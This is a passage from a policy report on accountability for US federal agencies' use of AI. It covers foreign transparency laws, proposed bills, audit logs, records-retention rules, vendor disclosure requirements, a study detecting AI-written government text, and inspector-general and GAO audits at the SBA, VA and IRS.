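France gives people affected by algorithmic decisions more information than the United States does. Its 2016 Digital Republic Act requires an agency that bases an individual decision on an algorithm to say so in the decision. The person can then ask for the main rules behind it, including the data used and how the algorithm weighted them in that person's case. Sanders and Schneier call the law arguably the international gold standard and say it also gives people the right to appeal to a human reviewer.

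With a French-style notice, the disability applicant would learn that a model had contributed to a decision, and on request she could learn that the agency had counted her recent move against her. She would not need to find the inventory or guess which entries concerned her. However, the law has exceptions for matters such as national security and the investigation of offenses, and an agency might argue that they cover a fraud score. Because the law concerns decisions, it also might not apply to a two-month hold if the agency regards the hold as an internal step.

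France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control. Since July 2020, a fully automated French decision that lacks the required notice can be void, which gives agencies a strong reason to comply. Yet France's Defender of Rights, an independent ombudsman, reported in November 2024 that agencies often neglected their transparency duties. These rights are also easier for organized groups to use than for individuals. In 2023, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published code it had obtained for older versions of a score that the family benefits agency used to select recipients for checks. Few recipients could have obtained the code alone or understood it.

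Britain concentrates on publication. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government bodies publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Each record has a plain summary and more detail on who is responsible, how the tool works, what data it uses and how staff oversee it, so it covers human oversight more fully than a typical American inventory entry does. But only government policy requires publication, and a record gives nobody a new right to contest a decision.

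The British government made the standard mandatory for departments in early 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records were online by that January. The number has since grown, but the slow start shows that calling a policy mandatory may achieve little if nobody checks which departments have failed to publish.

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, and many municipalities and ministries have contributed entries without a general legal duty to do so. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organizations had disclosed 433 AI systems to its auditors, only 5% of which the public could find in the register. Many of the 433 were still experiments, so the register's coverage of working systems may have been better than 5%. The organizations had not assessed the risks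 of more than half of the systems.

The best argument for publication is that it costs the government little and does not delay useful tools. It also lets outsiders look for errors that an agency would prefer to overlook. Like other "fire alarm" oversight, though, it depends on someone to complain. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped a welfare fraud detection system called SyRI, partly because its workings were too opaque to check. Civil rights groups brought the case, and the court ruled about five years after the system's legal rules took effect.

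The arrangements work better together. Self-governance could be enough for a tool that summarizes public comments, but a model that delays benefits should probably require outside approval and a notice to each person whose benefits are delayed. For the United States, the notice seems the most valuable single addition, because it would let people use their existing right to human review.

### Bills that would change the arrangement

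The *Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have required such notices. Representatives James Comer and Jamie Raskin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House oversight committee, introduced it in March 2024. It lapsed when that two-year Congress ended, as all unpassed bills do.

The bill would have left agencies in charge but made it much clearer who answered for each system. Before using a high-risk system, or one that handled records about individuals, an agency would have had to publish a "governance charter." The charter would have included:

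- the name and direct contact details of an official responsible for the system's outputs
- the data behind its training and testing
- a list of audits and risk assessments, with a contact for whoever carried them out
- how the agency used the output in its decisions, with any notice and appeal process

Agencies would have had to notify people whenever AI "substantively and meaningfully informed, augmented, or assisted" a decision, a much broader test than the current "principal basis" one. The disability agency could not have avoided giving notice merely by pointing out that a reviewer made the final decision. An agency head who wanted to withhold a charter for reasons other than classified information would have needed OMB's advance approval and would have had to notify Congress and the agency's inspector general.

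The bill had weaknesses. It gave primary responsibility for compliance to the chief information officer, who often buys the systems. It would also have let OMB define which systems were high-risk, and a narrow definition could have left few systems under that part of the charter requirement. But systems that used personal records would have needed a charter regardless of OMB's definition, and that included the fraud model, however the agency described it.

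The PREPARED for AI Act, a Senate bill from the same Congress, would have put Chief AI Officers and a system of risk levels into statute, but it lapsed too. H.R. 8516, the current bill on agency AI officers, will lapse unless Congress passes it before early January 2027.

The idea also has some support on the right. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, urges Congress to put the network of Chief AI Officers into law. The institute mainly wants to speed up adoption, and a statute written for that purpose could make the officers more permanent without making them more independent.

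### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. No public document appears to give it authority over agencies' own use of AI. According to the announcement, quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, the group will coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI and deal with companies, consumers and other outside groups. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the announcement did not specify any powers or oversight duties.

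The group's work so far has concerned AI companies and threats to the country. At its first meeting, on October 15, it set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The first committee is to develop ways for AI laboratories to warn the government of breaches and other failures. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that the White House's account of the meeting mentioned no new laws or rules. On December 3, members of the group met six companies to set dates for internal controls and outside audits under a voluntary accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those audits concern the companies' models, so they would not show whether an agency had used a model properly.

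The group's charter may allow it a larger role. Politico obtained a copy, and N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report on Politico's story, describes a broad mandate to decide how industry and the federal government should respond to AI threats to national security and civil liberties. The group must also write a report on AI risks, in which it could criticize how agencies use AI, but an agency would not have to change anything until the president, OMB or Congress acted on the report.

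Some members do have power over agencies, but it comes from their regular jobs rather than the task force. Scott Kupor, one of the group's vice chairs, runs the Office of Personnel Management, which wrote the August memo on AI in hiring. The Justice Department has created a related group, but The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes that group's job as coordinating investigations and prosecutions of AI misuse by others, and mentions no role in checking the department's own AI uses.

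Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group's 120-day term runs until about mid-February 2027. The White House chief of staff can extend the term or transfer the group's functions to an agency.

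## Evidence beyond what agencies report about themselves

An agency head, a regulator and a judge have different powers over an AI system, but all need evidence of what it did. The inventory provides little, because each agency writes its own entries and describes its uses in general terms. More detailed evidence comes from software logs, official files, contracts, bills and documents agencies publish.

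| Evidence | What it records | Who can usually see it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit logs | Individual uses of a system, step by step | The agency's technical staff, and often the vendor | Nobody turns logging on, or staff delete the entries too soon |
| Federal records | Material the agency used in official business | The agency, and later investigators and people who request it | The agency decides that a prompt or output was never a record |
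| Contracts and vendor documents | What the vendor promised and disclosed | Contracting staff; the public sees parts | The vendor describes its product vaguely |
| Purchase and usage data | Licenses, spending, users and volume | The agency, the vendor and sometimes GSA | The figures show how much staff use a tool, but not what depends on it |
| Published documents | Traces of AI in the wording | Anyone | Detectors make mistakes, and agencies publish little of their work |

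### Audit logs

An audit log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, produced and did, and under whose authority. A good log lets an investigator reconstruct a single decision without relying on anyone's memory.

Suppose the disability agency now also uses an AI agent to prepare cases. The AI agent looks up an applicant's details, passes them to the fraud-scoring model and drafts a letter, which a caseworker edits and sends. For one applicant whose payment is late, the log might contain the following:

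| What the log must hold | Entry for this applicant |
|---|---|
| Time | March 3, 10:14 to 10:19 a.m. |
| Model version | Scoring model 4.2, in use since March 1; name and version of the language model |
| Instructions | Count address changes in the past year; hold any application that scores above 80 |
| Input | The application, with two address changes |
| Tool calls | Searches of the agency's address file and a commercial address service, each returning one move |
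| Output | A score of 84 and a draft letter announcing a manual review |
| Human changes | The caseworker deleted one sentence and sent the letter 40 seconds after opening it |
| Authority | The caseworker's account, and the program manager's approval of the threshold of 80 |

The applicant tells the agency that she moved only once. The tool calls show that the two address sources spelled her street differently, so the AI agent counted one move twice. An analyst corrects the input, reruns version 4.2 and gets a score of 71, which would not have delayed her payment. The scoring model worked as designed, but the AI agent had prepared the data incorrectly. The agency can now search the log for other applicants with the same error.

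If the log had omitted the tool calls, the investigator would have seen only an input of two moves and the resulting score. Without the version number, the analyst might have tested a newer model and gotten a lower score for an unrelated reason. The log also has to keep the letter itself, because a language model can write different text from the same input. The entry on authority identifies the person who has to justify the threshold.

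Even a complete log has limits. The 40 seconds suggest that the caseworker barely read the letter, but she may have known the case already. The log also does not show why the model gives so much weight to a change of address. Someone with administrator access could alter the entries, so a copy should go to an office that does not run the program. Because the log contains medical and financial details, the agency has to restrict access to it and eventually delete it. A large agency would produce more entries than its staff could read, by a wide margin, and would need software to pick out the ones worth checking.

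None of the seven minimum practices for high-impact AI specifically requires a log like this. The Energy Department went further in a May 2026 letter to its contracting officers, which applies an OMB memorandum on language models. The letter requires contractors to maintain audit logs, and its standard contract clause requires them to provide features that let the government log and audit interactions. But the letter does not specify what a log must contain. It applies only where AI is a predominant part of the purchase, so it might not cover claims software that gained a fraud score in an update. For now, it also excludes the management contracts under which outside organizations run the department's national laboratories.

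Agencies may not have decided whether to monitor an AI system once it is in use. GAO surveyed ten officials building AI projects for the Pentagon, and three did not know whether there would be continuous monitoring after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### When AI material becomes a federal record

A log helps a later investigator only if the agency still has it. The Federal Records Act governs what agencies must keep. One reason for keeping records, according to the National Archives' *Annual Federal Records Management Reminders* (2026), is that they "allow officials to be held accountable for their actions." The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, dated August 21, 2026, explains how the act applies to AI. It does not cover a president's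 own records, which come under a separate law.

Under the guidance, information is a federal record if the agency made or received it in the course of public business and preserved it, or should preserve it, as evidence of its activities or for the information it contains. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a record. To decide whether material qualifies, the agency considers whether staff relied on it in a decision, shared it or put it into an agency system, and whether the agency controls it or needs it to meet a legal or business obligation.

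| Material | Probably a record if | Probably not a record if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Staff save it in an agency system and share it or use it officially | An employee keeps it only for personal convenience |
| Output | Staff save it in an agency system and use it in official business | Nobody acts on it |
| Audit trail | The agency captures it and uses it, for example in an investigation | It stays in the AI system and the agency does not act on it |
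| Meeting summary | Staff circulate it or treat it as the official account | One employee keeps it as a reminder |
| Software | The agency or its contractor wrote it or significantly modified it | It is a standard product such as ChatGPT or Gemini |

Under the rule on audit trails, an agency can log everything its employees do on an AI platform without the log becoming an official record. In one of the guidance's examples, security staff suspect an employee of misusing resources, so they capture that person's AI activity for a certain period and use it in their investigation, which makes the material a record. In the other example, an employee turns on the audit trail while doing early research for a white paper, then changes topic and never uses the results, so her trail is probably not a record. According to the guidance, some products let individual users turn audit trails on and off.

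An agency has not necessarily "received" AI-generated information that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively stores. The agency does receive it if someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes.

An agency can delete a non-record without the National Archives' approval. It can destroy a record only under an approved schedule, which sets how long the agency must keep that type of record. Two types have very short lives:

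- A **transitory** record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations. Staff can destroy it when they no longer need it.
- An **intermediary** record is one that staff use to create a later record. They can destroy it as soon as the later record exists.

The retention period for other records usually depends on the type of document, so an email written with AI follows the schedule for emails. The government-wide schedules do not yet cover agencies' AI policy documents or data kept solely for training AI, so an agency needs another approved schedule before it can destroy those.

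### What later investigators and requesters could miss

Agencies have practical reasons not to keep every AI exchange. The guidance mostly extends an old rule, since rough notes that nobody else sees or relies on were not federal records before AI either. There is also much more material now. The government had over 3.4 million AI users in May 2026, according to an official cited in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). If each made ten requests in one working day, agencies would have 34 million exchanges to store. Most would be trivial, many would contain personal information, and employees who knew that every half-formed question would be kept might switch to unapproved tools.

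But agencies often have to decide what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. An audit trail becomes a record when investigators use it, but they may not learn of a problem until the trail is gone. King County, Washington, deletes transitory chats with Microsoft's Copilot after 30 days, according to its *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026). If the disability agency did the same and an applicant complained after two months, the chats behind her letter would already be gone. The federal guidance lets agencies delete non-records and transitory records at least that quickly, though it sets no 30-day limit.

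The intermediary category creates a similar risk. An official could treat the caseworker's prompt and first draft as steps toward the final letter and delete both, leaving no evidence of what the caseworker had asked for or what she changed. That may be too broad a reading of the rule. An archived 2020 copy of *General Records Schedule 5.2*, which covers transitory and intermediary records, describes them as records that do not document significant decisions or actions, so a score that delays someone's benefits by two months should not qualify as either. But the agency has the main responsibility for deciding which records qualify, and it does not have to consult the National Archives first.

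The same gap affects requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which generally covers only records that an agency still has and controls. If staff have lawfully deleted a prompt, the agency can truthfully say it has nothing to release. If the chat exists only on a vendor's servers, the requester may have to argue that the agency controls it.

AI can also affect how the agency handles the request itself. The National Archives gives the example of an agency that requires its staff to keep the prompts they used to search for records with AI, because it may have to describe the search in a formal declaration. Agencies don't have to follow this example. Without the prompts, a requester could not tell whether the search missed documents because the prompts were too narrow.

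The guidance could create these gaps, but it is too early to know how much agencies will delete because of it. It does not change their duty to preserve evidence for lawsuits. It also restates the requirement that their records policies permit proper scrutiny by Congress and protect the rights of people affected by government actions. An agency that took these duties seriously would keep most of what an investigator needed to examine a benefits decision.

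According to ExecutiveGov, an Army memo of August 2025 requires system owners to capture and manage the records that AI tools generate, including prompts and all other user interactions. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* advises agencies to decide which outputs, prompts, inputs and sources to keep based on risk. The Australian approach seems better for a civilian agency. The disability agency could keep the full log of every benefits decision until the time for appeals and lawsuits had passed, and delete chats about meeting agendas after a month.

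### What vendors of language models must disclose

Some evidence about a system exists only at the company that built it, and an agency's best chance to obtain it is before signing the contract. OMB's memorandum M-26-04, issued on December 11, 2025, sets a minimum for large language models. Its purpose is to enforce two principles from an executive order against "woke AI." Models should be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they should not favor an ideology. Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

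- an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes such things as training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it. The optional list includes the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model, the types of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and any training done outside the United States. A vendor that sells another company's model may also have to disclose any changes it made. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It acknowledges that a reseller may know much less than the developer,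 and that the developer may not cooperate.

OMB also tells agencies to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the memorandum exempts national security systems, and agencies have to add the terms to existing contracts only to the extent practicable.

These disclosures were not designed to explain harm to individuals. The disability agency's fraud score does not come from a language model, so the agency would not automatically have to ask its vendor for any of them. The caseworkers' writing assistant is covered, but a model card would show how the model performed on standard tests, not how often the assistant's letters gave applicants the wrong payment date.

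The Energy Department's contract clause comes closer to what an investigator needs. Contractors must give advance written notice of material changes to the model, its training data or its safety settings if the changes are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of its outputs. They must also repeat their compliance checks every year and provide evaluation results on request. An agency could learn from the notices that a vendor was replacing a product's model while keeping the product's name.

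The Pentagon adopted contract templates on October 20, 2026, in a memo by John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy. The Vanguard USA, citing DefenseScoop, reports that the memo has three attachments. One helps the office that wants the product choose which disclosures to require, another provides wording for the solicitation, and the third provides contract terms. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* adds that contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output, and that the requirements also apply to subcontractors. Parts of the department can adapt the wording to a purchase's complexity and risk. Lyskawa (2026) writes in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that the language is broad enough that officials might apply it unevenly and deter smaller firms from bidding.

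The templates may not give the Pentagon much more technical evidence, because its January 2026 AI strategy could make oversight and testing harder to require. The strategy calls for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of a model. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that with this as the standard term, "oversight becomes something the government must justify adding." She expects it to affect audit rights, data rights and testing duties. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy, notes that it also treats testing and evaluation as an obstacle that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. The Pentagon could therefore receive more documentation of a model's political neutrality even as fewer tests are done of whether the model works.

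### What vendors withhold

Vendors are especially reluctant to disclose training data and source code. At the end of 2024, agencies lacked access to the source code for at least 105 of the 227 AI uses they said affected rights or safety, according to Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*. For at least 25, they reported having no documentation of the training and evaluation data. The veterans' health service was acquiring a model to predict chronic disease but did not know how the company had obtained the veterans' medical records used to train it.

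Companies argue that such details are trade secrets and that a model card tells a customer enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged OMB to bar agencies from requesting specific training data, and Palantir asked for leeway to describe risks in the way that suited each product. These objections have some merit, since most agencies could do little with a language model's source code, and a rule that drove away good suppliers would leave agencies with worse tools. But they do not justify withholding the origin of medical records or the results of tests on people like those the agency serves.

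Model cards also vary a great deal. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that OMB sets no minimum level of detail. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes the training data only as "diverse datasets" from broad categories of sources, such as public information on the internet. When xAI first released Grok 4, it published no card, and its card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias." Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has pressed OMB for stricter purchasing rules, but anyone can check what these cards contain.

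Hickok also objects that vendors evaluate their own models and that user complaints usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. The objection about evaluation is persuasive, because companies can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. The one about user complaints is only partly right, because M-26-04 also requires each agency to create a process for its own staff to report outputs that violate the principles. But it does not require anyone to publish those reports, so one agency may not learn of a fault that another has already found.

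For most investigations, an agency would gain more from notice of model changes, access to logs and permission to run its own tests than from source code. Vendors can provide all of these without revealing how they built the model.

### Purchase and usage data

Purchase data can reveal AI that nobody reported. In its letter, the Energy Department tells contracting officers to determine whether a planned purchase includes AI and to document the answer. If every agency did this, staff could compare the contract files with the inventory and ask about any AI product that had no entry. The comparison would work better if OMB restored contract identification numbers to the inventory.

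Spending is a poor guide to how much an agency uses a tool, though, because a department could give a chatbot to tens of thousands of people for almost nothing. Under an 18-month contract signed in September 2025, xAI provides Grok to the government for $0.42 per agency, and OpenAI offered its product for $1, according to Hickok.

The inventory's consolidated form records a range of licenses or users, but a platform's usage data can show how many people use the tool each day, in which offices and for how long. Suppose the disability agency has reported only that staff use an AI assistant for drafting, but usage data show that the claims office uploads 900 applicants' files on a typical day and every other office uploads almost none. An official would have good reason to ask whether caseworkers were using the assistant to evaluate claims, because that use could be high-impact.

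Usage figures also require careful interpretation. The total of 3.4 million users exceeds the roughly two million civilian federal employees, so it must include military personnel or contractors, or count some people more than once. Hickok reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has more than 3 million military and civilian users. Most of the total may therefore reflect use at the Pentagon, which files no inventory.

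The agency and the vendor can see detailed usage data, and GSA can see some of it for platforms it runs, but the public usually gets only an occasional total. The data also omit employees' use of AI through personal accounts. A high user count does not mean that important decisions depend on a tool, and a tool with few users can still affect many people. For example, a fraud score that runs automatically each night might have one registered user but affect every applicant.

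### Traces of AI in public documents

Outsiders don't need permission to look for signs of AI in what agencies publish. Atkinson and O'Bryan tested this approach in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study for a July 2026 workshop. They collected 3,068 documents from ten sources and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that tries to detect AI-written text.

Four of the sources were American: news from the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, AI-related documents in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), the Army journal *Military Review*, and news from the White House science office. The six Chinese sources included the internet regulator, the science ministry and the army's newspaper. The researchers took up to 100 documents per source from each of 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026 (through April 25).

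Pangram divides a document into sections, classifies each one and reports the fraction of the text that appears to be AI-generated, from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged these fractions for each source and then for each country, giving every source equal weight. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the averages were close to zero for all ten sources. By 2026 they had risen:

| Country or source | Average fraction flagged, 2026 | 95% interval |
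|---|---|---|
| United States, all four sources | 0.05 | 0.01–0.11 |
| *Military Review* | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
| DARPA news | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 |
| China, all six sources | 0.07 | 0.02–0.12 |
| Internet regulator | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Science ministry | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |

The American average means that Pangram flagged about 5% of the text in a typical document, not that 5% of officials use AI. The two countries' intervals overlap almost completely, so the study does not show that Chinese officials use AI more. Only four of the ten sources had a statistically significant signal. The Federal Register documents and the White House science office did not, though the office's 2026 sample contained just five documents.

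Pangram's maker and the training organization BlueDot Impact helped pay for the study. The company benefits if its detector looks useful, so someone else should repeat the work with another tool. The 2021 baseline is partly reassuring, because a detector that mistook dull official prose for AI would have flagged the older documents too. But the baseline cannot show how much AI text Pangram misses, or whether officials' own style has changed since 2021. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite independent evaluations that rate Pangram the best commercial detector, but they acknowledge that it has had little independent testing in Chinese.

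The study also measures only AI use in published writing, which is one part of government AI use. It would miss fraud scoring and face recognition, for example, because they would leave no trace in a press release. Officers and defense researchers write most of the essays in *Military Review*, and their use of chatbots to polish those essays reveals little about the Army's own systems. Detectors can also fail when someone paraphrases the text, and Pangram's score does not show whether AI wrote a passage or only edited it.

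Still, the method covers agencies that the inventory does not, including the Defense Department, which has the two highest-scoring American sources. Outsiders can repeat the measurement without the department's cooperation. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest measuring a fixed set of sources every month, publishing the selection rules beforehand, and using any change in the scores to decide where to conduct interviews or search purchasing records. They warn that the method could produce false accusations or encourage officials to disguise their use of AI, and they advise against confident claims about individual documents.

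## Inspectors general, auditors, Congress and the courts

Outsiders can learn a little from an agency's public documents. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can ask for the agency's contracts, internal messages and logs, and can interview its staff, but they cannot order it to change anything. Congress and the courts can order changes, though they seldom act until an auditor, a reporter or an injured person brings them a problem.

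### An audit from start to finish

An audit compares what an agency does with what it should be doing. The auditors first choose criteria, such as a statute, an OMB memorandum or the agency's own policy. They collect documents and data, interview staff, and often test a sample. Then they describe the gaps, recommend fixes and send the agency a draft report. The final report normally includes the agency's reply, and the auditors keep each recommendation open until the agency shows that it has acted.

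The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) assessed the agency against OMB's AI directives in an advisory published on September 28, 2026. FedScoop reports that the inspector general credited the SBA with "initial steps." But the SBA had not convened its AI governance board, finished an AI strategy, written a policy on generative AI or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses.

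The finding about the board shows why it helps to have someone check an agency's own account. Earlier in 2026, SBA officials told GAO that an AI governance council was working on pilot projects, according to FedScoop. The council and the board may be separate bodies, or officials may have worked on the pilots without meeting formally. But the SBA's description made its oversight sound further along than the inspector general found it to be.

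The main disagreement was over the fraud-detection pilot that the SBA had left out of its inventory. The agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for the pilot in January. In July, the SBA (2026) announced a "new phase" in which it would use the software to identify, investigate and help prosecute fraud in pandemic relief programs. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not a high-impact use, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

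The inspector general has the better case, although the managers could argue that an investigator checks each flag before anyone is accused. A flag can lead to a criminal investigation of a borrower. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses also includes fraud detection in public benefits, and pandemic relief closely resembles those benefits.

The SBA agreed with all six recommendations, so the inspector general counts them as resolved, but will close them only after seeing evidence that the SBA has carried them out. The recommendation on high-impact uses is to create a better process for identifying them. The SBA could do that and still decide that the fraud pilot isn't a high-impact use.

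SBA managers said they had spent the past year improving the agency's networks, cloud computing and other infrastructure, which more advanced tools would need. That is a reasonable priority for an agency with old technology. But the SBA's chief information officer is also its Chief AI Officer, so the same official has to make time for both the upgrades and the missing safeguards.

### Clinical chat tools at Veterans Affairs

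An inspector general can also examine how staff use a tool that the agency considers low-risk. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General, covers two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, both of which VA staff may use with patients' information. The inspectors' criteria included M-25-21, outside guidance on safe AI in health care, and the department's bulletin on generative AI.

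The VA had no way to measure how often clinicians used the chatbots for patient care, so the inspectors sorted all 135 prompts that employees had shared on an internal application. They classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing and six for other purposes. This is good evidence that some clinicians were using the chatbots to write notes. The clinical share of all chatbot use may not be 59%, however, because people who share prompts are probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

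The VA already classified another note-writing tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact. The tool listens to a patient's visit and drafts the medical record, and the VA tests and monitors it accordingly. The VA applied no such safeguards to the chatbots, although most of the clinical prompts asked for similar work. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot can write a new medical record.

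The inspectors also searched the system staff use to report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year. They found no mention of AI. Even if chatbots contributed to errors, the reports might not have shown it, because the form had no category for AI and the VA could not identify records written with it. A safety manager might report that a patient received the wrong treatment without knowing that a chatbot had drafted the note that led to it.

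VA OIG therefore showed that the VA could not detect a problem, not that a patient had been harmed. It relied on a study of AI-written clinical documentation elsewhere for the likely error rate. That study found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The VA's rate could be higher or lower, depending on the model, the prompts and how carefully clinicians check the text.

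The review prompted some changes before it was finished. In January 2026, the inspectors sent the VA an early warning (VA OIG, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The VA then gave its patient safety center a seat on an AI subcommittee and planned to add an AI category to the error-reporting system. The center had asked for that category in 2025 but had not received a decision.

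The VA's target date for two larger fixes is April 2027, 15 months after the warning. It agreed to evaluate whether the chatbots need the same safeguards as Ambient AI Scribe, and agreed in principle to define which clinical uses are permissible. The recommendations do not require clinicians to stop using the chatbots in the meantime.

One VA leader defended the light oversight by citing instructions to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." M-25-21 directs agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, but also to match their safeguards to the risks. An official who follows only the first instruction can believe he is complying.

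The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence, and checked its output against the originals. They concluded that this use was not high-impact because they did not base decisions principally on the output. That is consistent with their criticism of the VA, since OMB's high-impact label depends on how people use a product.

### Missing entries at the tax service

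GAO audited the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from April 2024 to March 2026. The auditors checked the agency's June 2025 internal inventory of AI uses for blank fields and inconsistent dates, and found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the active uses had no statement of how the AI would benefit the agency.

Checking the inventory's entries cannot reveal uses that nobody entered, so the auditors also read other documents and interviewed the officials responsible for tools that seemed to be missing. They found that the criminal investigation unit had several AI tools for gathering online information to build cases, none of them in the inventory. An earlier GAO audit had found that the inventory also omitted the use of AI by ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, partly with biometric technology. IRS officials said they hadn't known that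 ID.me was using AI.

These omissions occurred because some officials did not realize that the rules covered AI supplied by contractors, and because procurement staff had not searched the agency's existing contracts for AI. Thousands of documents remained unexamined, although the IRS already owned software, listed in its AI inventory, that could search the full text of its contracts.

The IRS disputed one finding about what counts as a separate use. It had built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later began using the model to choose taxpayers for enforcement audits. The IRS listed all three uses in one entry because they had similar goals. GAO wanted separate entries, which seems right, because a model that works well for research could be unfair or inaccurate when another unit applies it to different taxpayers.

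GAO (2026) also published details of 57 uses from the internal inventory in a supplement to its audit report.

The IRS agreed with all eight recommendations, but it may struggle to carry them out. In early 2025 it suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries because the AI governance team had lost staff. Its research office said 63 employees who had worked on AI, some of them part-time, had left. By December 2025 the IRS had implemented only two of the 16 recommendations in three earlier GAO reports that touched on its use of AI.

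### What auditors cannot do

An agency can accept an auditor's recommendations and then do very little about them. The auditor can publish the lack of progress, tell Congress and audit the agency again, but cannot withhold money or shut down a system. A good argument for this limit is that an auditor who could overrule program managers would become partly responsible for the program, and so would have a reason to judge it leniently in the next audit.

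Public trackers make inaction easier to notice, but they can be unreliable. A federal website lists a 2025 audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration of the AI that the IRS uses to select taxpayers for examination. The page shows three recommendations in total and six still open.

Auditors also cover many subjects besides AI. The SBA's inspector general must oversee all of the agency's programs while pursuing pandemic-era fraud, and SBA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) estimates that hundreds of billions of dollars were at risk or went to ineligible borrowers. Auditors may not return to an agency's AI governance for years.

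Few auditors are trained to test a model, and neither the VA nor the IRS audit describes an attempt to measure whether a model's answers were correct. An auditor can still do a good deal without that training. At the disability agency, an auditor could learn that nine in ten flagged applicants were cleared just by comparing the fraud scores with the reviewers' final decisions. But finding out why the model penalizes people who have moved would require a specialist and probably the vendor's cooperation.

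### The dismissal of inspectors general

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general across the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* reports that they learned of the dismissals in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities," and that their agencies cut off their access to offices, devices and networks. Eight of them sued, including those from the VA, the SBA and the Defense Department.

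The Inspector General Act lets a president remove an inspector general for almost any reason, but only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive explanation specific to that person. Trump provided neither. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes concluded that he had violated the Act but refused to reinstate eight of the inspectors general he had fired. She wrote that losing 30 days in office "is not irreparable harm," according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent the notice and dismissed them again a month later.

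Judge Reyes postponed the remaining questions, including whether the eight were entitled to other remedies, until the Supreme Court decided a case about the Federal Trade Commission. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not limit the president to removing the commission's members "for cause," and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

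Chief Justice Roberts based the decision on accountability. "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him," he wrote, as quoted by Texas Standard. On this view, officials answer to the president, who answers to voters. But the president and voters can judge only what they know about, and inspectors general are one of the main ways they find out.

In a separate, narrow ruling, the Court let Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve keep her job while her lawsuit continues. The administration had not let her argue her case before dismissing her, according to the National Constitution Center. The Court was therefore willing to enforce that procedural step, but it has long treated the Federal Reserve as a special case.

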